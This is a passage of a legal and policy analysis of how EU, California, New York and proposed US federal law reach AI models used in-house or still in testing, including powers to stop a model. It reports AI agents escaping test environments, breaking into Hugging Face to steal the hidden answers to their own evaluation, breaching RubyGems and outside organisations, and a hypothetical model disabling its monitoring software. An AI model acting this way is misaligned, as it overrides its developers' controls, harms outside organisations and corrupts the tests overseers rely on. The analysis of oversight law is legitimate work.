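Suppose a company sells a chatbot that refuses to help with cyberattacks, and gives its own researchers the same model without the refusals. The Commission would be in its best position to act on the internal version in this case, because the model is already on the EU market. The Commission also treats a provider's duties as starting with the pre-training run, so two versions from the same run would seem to share them.

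The code supports this view because it requires a Model Report to describe the versions a company uses as well as those it sells, and to explain how their risks and safeguards differ. An employee could therefore report that managers had omitted the in-house version without safeguards. The company's best defence would be that later training had made this version a different model. That argument becomes more plausible as the company adds more training.

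#### A model still in testing

The company's argument under Article 2(8) is strongest when it is still testing the model and nobody relies on the model for work. If the company later releases the model, the Commission can examine whether the company assessed the risks properly during the tests, but the Commission may never have that opportunity if the company abandons the model.

The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. If a model escaped its test environment and reached the internet, the Commission could argue that the test had become a real-world one. But the Act defines real-world testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is hard to fit into that definition.

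### The AI Office's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The dispute over testing became practical in the summer of 2026. The Next Web reported that two OpenAI models, including its flagship, Sol, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during another test.

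The AI Office was already questioning developers. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests, Soares reported. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about the break-ins, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Among other things, the office asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). It also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected any organisations based in the EU, Stanciuc reported.

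#### The lawyers' objection

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He said lawmakers hadn't anticipated agents escaping during tests, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to describe an escaped agent as put into service. His comments appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews article.

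An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different view. The official said the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The attack on Hugging Face met that condition because it affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but the Act's wording gives little support for doing so. "Placing on the market" and "putting into service" both involve supplying something, and a company whose agent escapes hasn't supplied it to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing, and described the Act as product legislation.

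#### The risk-assessment theory

The Commission may not need to treat the escape as a release. Under another theory, described in Stanciuc's account of a Bloomberg report, the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The company would then have breached its duties before the attack, by failing to foresee that its agents might get out or failing to isolate them well enough.

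This theory has more support in the text, because Article 55 requires a provider to assess risks from a model's development. But it works only if Article 55 applied to the model at the time. For Sol, that may depend on whether OpenAI had placed a version of it on the EU market and whether the version in the test counts as the same model. For an experimental model that OpenAI never released, the Commission would have to overcome the exclusions in both Article 2(8) and Article 3(63).

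Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or slip to January. Opening a case wouldn't restrict any model, but it would commit the Commission to a legal theory that the companies could challenge, and a court could eventually decide how far the research exclusions extend.

#### An incident that OpenAI didn't report

Another incident may raise the same question through the duty to report. In May 2026, OpenAI agents got into RubyGems, a site where programmers download software packages. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed its agents' role and said they had only been trying to get internet access for harmless tasks.

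Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI hadn't filed a formal incident report. It also says the Act doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If the Commission fined a company for failing to report an incident in testing, the company would probably raise the same objections about scope.

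### What SB 53 requires about internal use

SB 53 covers internal use more clearly. A large frontier developer's safety framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also review its assessments and safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" in-house. If it reports a critical safety incident, it must say whether the incident involved internal use.

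The law doesn't define "extensively". As Kwon and Casper point out, the word could refer to how long a company has used the model, how many people use it or how much the company depends on the results. This uncertainty matters most in the early weeks, when a few engineers are trying out a new model and managers can still call the work testing.

#### Confidential summaries for the Office of Emergency Services

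A large developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public can't see these summaries, which are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

Suppose a summary shows that an in-house model has twice switched off the software that monitors it. Under SB 53, the office can't demand the test data, examine the model or order the company to stop using it. Kwon and Casper read the law as allowing the office to pass such a summary to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The most useful recipient would be the Attorney General, who has a general subpoena power and can go to court.

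California's Attorney General would still need a breach of law to act. A company that honestly reports an alarming result and follows its framework has complied with SB 53, however dangerous the model may be. But SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a summary that leaves out a failed test could lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Failing to send a summary can also lead to a penalty.

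An employee who has seen both the test and the summary can discover such an omission, but the office can't do so by reading the summary, because the company writes it and doesn't have to attach evidence. But SB 53's special protection covers a report to the Attorney General, not to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General may never have seen the summary. In that case, he would have to get a copy from the office to compare it with the employee's account.

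### Whether nuisance law goes further

Public nuisance law applies to internal use more readily than the AI Act does, because it addresses harm to the community whether or not the company has released anything. The state's suit against OpenAI already relies on it for models in testing. The older law of nuisance also covers dangers a business keeps on its own property. In *Heeg v. Licht* (1880), New York's highest court held that storing gunpowder could be a nuisance even if the owner had taken care, depending on the place, the amount and the surroundings.

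A lawyer for the state could describe an in-house model with hacking skills in much the same way. The company would reply that the danger of gunpowder near a fire is well known, whereas the danger from its model is a prediction based on tests. It would also point to its safeguards. The state's case would depend on details that an insider may know, such as whether the model has internet access, who can switch it off and how often it has tried to get around its limits.

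California's computer crime law also applies to a model that has not been released, because it concerns unauthorised access to someone else's computer. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under that law over the Hugging Face attack, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law can help after a model has broken into another organisation, but it does little to help an employee prevent the first break-in.

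### Federal powers over internal use

| Power | What it depends on | Effect on purely internal use |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, deception | A misleading claim to consumers | The FTC can act on the claim, which the company can then correct |
| FTC, unfairness | Actual or likely injury to consumers | Possible if the model is likely to harm outsiders |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | A consumer product in distribution | None |
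| Food and Drug Administration | A medical product | None for a general research model |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | A misleading statement to investors | The SEC can act on the statement, not the model |
| Export controls | An export, or a release of controlled technology to a foreign national | Can cover foreign staff and transfers abroad |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A foreign threat and a foreign interest in the dealings | Little, if the company and its staff are American |
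| Defense Production Act | A national defence need | Officials can demand records; they have no clear power to stop the use |
| Government purchasing | A sale to the government | None |

The FTC's power over unfair practices is the most flexible of these, because a company could be liable for running tests that let its agents into other organisations' systems. But if a model stays securely contained, the FTC would have trouble showing that consumers are likely to suffer injury.

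Export controls restrict who may use a model in-house, but not what the company does with it. Officials could use the Defense Production Act to get accurate information about an unreleased model, but they would need another law or the company's agreement to restrict it.

### Three gaps, tested against the events of 2026

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how existing and proposed US and EU laws deal with internal use. Later events support the first finding, provide little evidence about the second and complicate the third.

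#### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper argued that companies could avoid oversight because the line between exempt research and regulated use is unclear. The dispute over the AI Office's inquiry supports this, since the Commission, outside lawyers and academics disagree about whether the same provisions apply to tests that ended in real attacks. SB 53 produced a similar problem even though it explicitly mentions internal use. A state official said the attack on Hugging Face didn't meet the law's threshold for an incident report.

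Kwon and Casper were relatively optimistic about the AI Act. Relying partly on Pistillo's earlier work, they thought it would cover most general-purpose models in operational use in-house. The inquiry hasn't tested that view, because it concerns models in testing rather than in operational use.

#### Rules that assume a finished product

An in-house model can change every week as engineers train it on company data or connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper warned that occasional reviews would miss these changes, especially when the company itself decides which ones are important enough to report. Under the EU's code, for example, a company must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that a change has "materially undermined" the report's conclusions. A series of small changes might never trigger an update, even if together they made the model much more capable.

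The known incidents of 2026 provide less evidence for this gap. They mostly involved agents escaping from tests, and no public account attributes one to the gradual changes that Kwon and Casper describe. The incidents do show how slow a quarterly schedule is. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so it could have ended nearly three months before the next summary was due.

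#### Authorities that don't know what to ask for

Kwon and Casper's third finding was that internal use gives outsiders no signals, such as user complaints or tests by independent researchers. Regulators therefore can't tell which models exist. They may also lack the power to demand the information that would show whether a law applies. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, partly addresses this by requiring large developers to register with the state, but it doesn't require them to list their in-house models.

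The incidents complicate this finding, because an escaped model leaves signs that outsiders can notice. Hugging Face detected the attack and told OpenAI about it. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that RubyGems' maintainers noticed suspicious activity within days and that outside researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents. But OpenAI didn't confirm its role until September, about four months after the attack. On the standard schedule, it would have had to send California at least one confidential summary during that time, though the public can't know whether the summary mentioned RubyGems.

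Authorities also demanded information without settling whether their laws covered the models. California's Attorney General used his general subpoena power, and the AI Office sent requests to companies it already dealt with because they sell other models in the EU. Both methods would have been harder to use against a developer that had never released anything and was unknown to the authorities.

Companies still mostly decide what outsiders learn. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that companies choose how, when and what to disclose after an AI breakout, and that governments are demanding change. Outsiders learn least about a model that runs quietly inside the company and never escapes, and only an insider is likely to tell an authority that it exists.

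### Version B of the test case

In version B, the company uses a model for its own research even though its framework forbids extensive in-house use until new safeguards have passed review. Because there is no launch date, an authority can take several weeks to gather evidence, which partly makes up for a report without documents. But the danger continues during those weeks, and managers have time to change the records or the framework.

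The employee should start with California's Attorney General, because SB 53 protects the report and the company has broken a rule in its own framework. The Attorney General could ask the Office of Emergency Services for the company's latest summary and subpoena the test record. If the summary didn't mention the failed test, he would have evidence of a misleading statement as well as a breach of the framework. He could then ask a judge to stop the in-house use under SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law together, though that combination is untested.

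The employee could also use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, and should tell the office whether anyone in Europe uses the model. If researchers in a Paris office use it, the Commission could argue that the company has put a system into service in the EU and must therefore assess and reduce the model's risks. It could demand the test record and try to run its own evaluation. The company would probably object that the Act doesn't apply, and that dispute might last months before the Commission could request any safeguard. The objection is much weaker if the model is an unguarded version of one the company already sells in Europe.

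In the United States, a Commerce Department licence requirement for foreign researchers might slow the company considerably if it employs many of them, but the research could continue. To act, the FTC would need evidence that the model was likely to harm people outside the company.

A determined company could avoid most of these claims. It could publish a looser framework, correct its summary, keep the model away from its European offices and give access only to US citizens and permanent residents. California could still seek a penalty for the earlier breach. To stop the company from using the model, the Attorney General would probably have to rely on nuisance law and persuade a judge that the model was likely to get out and harm the public.

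## Bills written to give a government the power to stop a model

California and New York lawmakers each passed a bill that banned dangerous releases and let the state ask a judge to enforce the ban. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York removed the ban from its bill before it took effect. Several proposals in Congress would give a federal official the power to stop a model, but none is law.

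### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. A developer could not release such a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". Critical harm included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
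- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that committed serious crimes with little human oversight.

The rule also covered internal use. A company could train and evaluate a dangerous model but could not use it for anything else, so the company in version B of the test case would probably have broken the law by using its model to build the next one.

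The Attorney General could have sought an injunction before anyone was hurt. The *IT Corp.* presumption of public harm would have helped him, since SB 1047 itself provided for an injunction. He could have sought a civil penalty only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used in training. For the cheapest model the bill covered, that was

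0.10 × $100 million = $10 million,

or ten times the maximum under SB 53. The bill also protected contractors who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have barred a developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The final bill dropped this ban.

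Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller, specialised ones. He also thought the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting.

Newsom's first objection is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later and which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. His second objection is somewhat persuasive against the duties that SB 53's predecessor placed on every large model, but less so against the power to stop a release, because a judge would have needed proof that the particular model posed an unreasonable risk.

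California is reconsidering the idea. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a November report, commissioned by Governor Newsom, that recommends letting the state issue emergency shutdown orders. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on its recommendations with the Legislature from January. On 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package of bills that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and ensure that emergency shutdown plans exist, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A duty to have a shutdown plan would not by itself let an official order a shutdown.

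### New York's RAISE Act

After the fight over SB 1047, state bills shifted from liability towards transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was a partial exception. The version the Legislature passed in June 2025 barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

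| | As passed in June 2025 | As signed and amended |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous deployment | Forbidden | Not forbidden in itself |
| Level of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Internal use | Within the ban, except for developing or evaluating models | Within the safety framework and confidential summaries |
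| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

The original act also let New York's Attorney General seek an injunction. The amended act relies on penalties, so to seek an injunction she would probably have to use an older state law against repeated or persistent illegality in business, much as California's Attorney General uses the Unfair Competition Law.

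Kwon and Casper note that the act has no whistleblower protections of its own. New York's general labour law fills much of that gap by protecting employees, former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This group is wider than SB 53's covered employees.

### The proposals in Congress

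*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three current proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025.

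| Bill | Who could stop a model | On what ground | Internal use | Role for an insider report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Commerce Secretary | An imminent catastrophic risk | Covered | Could supply evidence for an order |
| MONITOR | Commerce regulator | The developer lacks approval | Unclear | Could inform the decision on approval |
| SAFE | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate one in an emergency | Covered | Could go to government evaluators inside the company |
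| Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, through daily fines | The developer has not taken part in the evaluation programme | Not enforceable | Could tell evaluators what to request |

#### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original bill in July 2026. The last entry in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's November revision, which Obernolte has not formally joined, adds catastrophic risk from self-improving AI and drops the July plan to override parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

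The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
2. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
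3. A provisional order takes effect and expires after 45 days.
4. After a full written finding, the Secretary can issue a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew it only on a fresh finding.
5. The company can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.

An order need not stop the whole model. The Secretary could limit it to certain users or purposes, or lift it for any version with specified safeguards. A company that disobeyed would face civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. A year of defiance could cost

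365 × $10 million = $3.65 billion,

compared with about $19.4 million for disobeying an FTC order. Wilful violations would also be crimes.

The bill allows an order only when a catastrophic risk is "present or impending". It keeps SB 53's thresholds for such a risk, which are 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An official who learned that a model was likely to cause several attacks, each doing $200 million in damage, would have no emergency power over it.

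The bill's regular reviews use a different standard. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years must hire a licensed outside verifier. The verifier asks whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is

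0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million,

and a popular model could easily produce more than $50 million in benefits. A verifier who did the sum this way would approve the model, although many people would want stronger safeguards against a disaster of that size.

A verifier that finds that a model fails this standard and poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The summary mentions no similar deadline for acting on an employee's report. But the Secretary's power depends on the risk, not on who reported it, so an employee could go to the department directly. The department could then order an extra assessment to check earlier findings or monitor a significant change in risk.

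#### The MONITOR Act

Under Schiff's bill, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models before Washington turned against regulation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Outside verification organisations would assess the models. Senator Schiff had also praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). A licence requirement for releasing a model may not apply to one that stays in-house, so coverage of version B would depend on whether the bill defines release broadly or regulates internal use separately.

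#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. An insider could report concerns to the evaluators, who would already have access to the model and could check the report without waiting for a subpoena.

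The draft goes furthest on internal use. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how much computing power the company uses to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

Jacobs described the emergency power as one to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Secretary would get that power almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Until then, an insider's warning might have to meet the emergency standard.

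#### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. It would ban developers from releasing an advanced model without complying with the programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department could demand code, training data and weights. A company that handed over everything could still release a model that did badly in the tests, because the ban depends on whether the developer cooperated. Kwon and Casper found that the bill provides no enforcement against a model used only in-house, whatever its capabilities.

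#### The chances of passage

Bills that Congress has not passed before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress. Some Republicans also support a power to stop models. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), Brett Guthrie, who chairs the committee considering the FRONTIER Act, backs a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently.

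### Proposals from Anthropic and its chief executive

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the government be able to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside the companies, but opposes a general pause.

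The wait would apply automatically to the kind of internal use in version B, so an employee would not have to persuade an official to act before the work began. An authority would have two or three months to check a report, though it would need a power to extend the wait if the report proved true. A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps, none of which counted as "much stronger".

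Anthropic had circulated a more limited draft bill in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above SB 53's thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. That seems right if the new power replaced existing ones, because the Commerce Department's export letter in June did not depend on a finding of imminent catastrophe.

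### The test case if these bills were law

With ten days until the launch, the employee could ask the Commerce Secretary for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could issue one without a judge's approval, but would have to conclude that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. One disputed test might not support that conclusion.

The MONITOR Act would help the employee more if the company was still waiting for approval, since the company could not launch the model until the regulator was satisfied. The employee would only have to raise enough doubt for the regulator to keep asking questions. After approval, the employee would have to persuade the regulator to reopen its decision. Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators inside the company might already have seen the failed test, and could rerun it if they hadn't.

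In version B, the FRONTIER and SAFE bills would let the Secretary restrict the model without showing that the company had released anything. The 2025 Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not help.

### Approval before release, or a power to stop afterwards

Supporters of prior approval want the developer to prove that a model is safe enough, because the developer holds most of the evidence. Maloy said developers should show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used. A coalition letter to senators, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites whistleblower accounts and the summer's incidents as reasons to examine models before both internal and external deployment. Approval matters most for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, since no later order can retrieve every copy.

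A power to stop a model after its release disrupts fewer companies than licensing does, because officials use it only when they see a particular danger. It can also deal with problems that testers missed, such as the way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards that Amazon's researchers found after its release. A licensing law would therefore still need an emergency power. An emergency power can work without licensing if officials learn of the danger in time, but without routine reviews they would depend more on insiders to tell them.

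#### Delay and mistakes

Critics of prior approval worry that it would hold back useful models and let foreign competitors catch up. The delay would depend largely on the regulator's staff. In comments on a proposed federal approval system, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that CAISI would need enough people and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. It also suggested that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. Lawmakers could set a deadline for each review, but they would have to decide whether a model could be released if the regulator hadn't finished testing it.

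Regulators would also make mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models are truly dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous models and 99 safe ones, so the share of flagged models that were dangerous would be

9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8%.

An agency that blocked every flagged model would usually be wrong. An insider report can change those odds. If 200 of every 1,000 models that insiders warn about are dangerous, the same test would flag 180 dangerous models and 80 safe ones, and the share would rise to

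180 ÷ (180 + 80) ≈ 69%.

These figures are invented, but they show why an agency should treat a failed test more seriously when a credible employee has independently described the same danger. They also suggest that short orders can be useful, because wrongly delaying a safe model for a few weeks does much less harm than banning it, and the agency can use the time to run a better test.

#### Capture by large companies

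Large developers can afford lawyers and evaluators that a start-up can't, so a licensing law could protect them from competition. Axios reported that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by requiring outside verifiers only for the largest developers, although its emergency power also covers smaller developers.

Companies can also weaken a law in their own favor. Anthropic's October draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that wants repeat business could still feel pressure to be lenient. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would avoid that problem, but some might hope to work for the companies later.

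#### Political misuse

An official with the power to stop dangerous models might also use it against a developer that has angered the president. This concern has some basis, since a federal judge found that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for its speech. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Commerce Secretary must consult a new under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. A provisional order could ruin a launch even if the company won its hearing a month later.

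Supporters can reply that the government already has a similar power with fewer restraints, because the Commerce Department can send export letters without a hearing. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to give reasons, justify the order at a hearing and send a copy to Congress. Lawmakers could add protection by making each provisional order expire unless a judge confirmed it within, say, two weeks.

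The July text would also make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could not avoid the hearing by using another law. But an administration could still send an export letter citing concern about foreign access instead.
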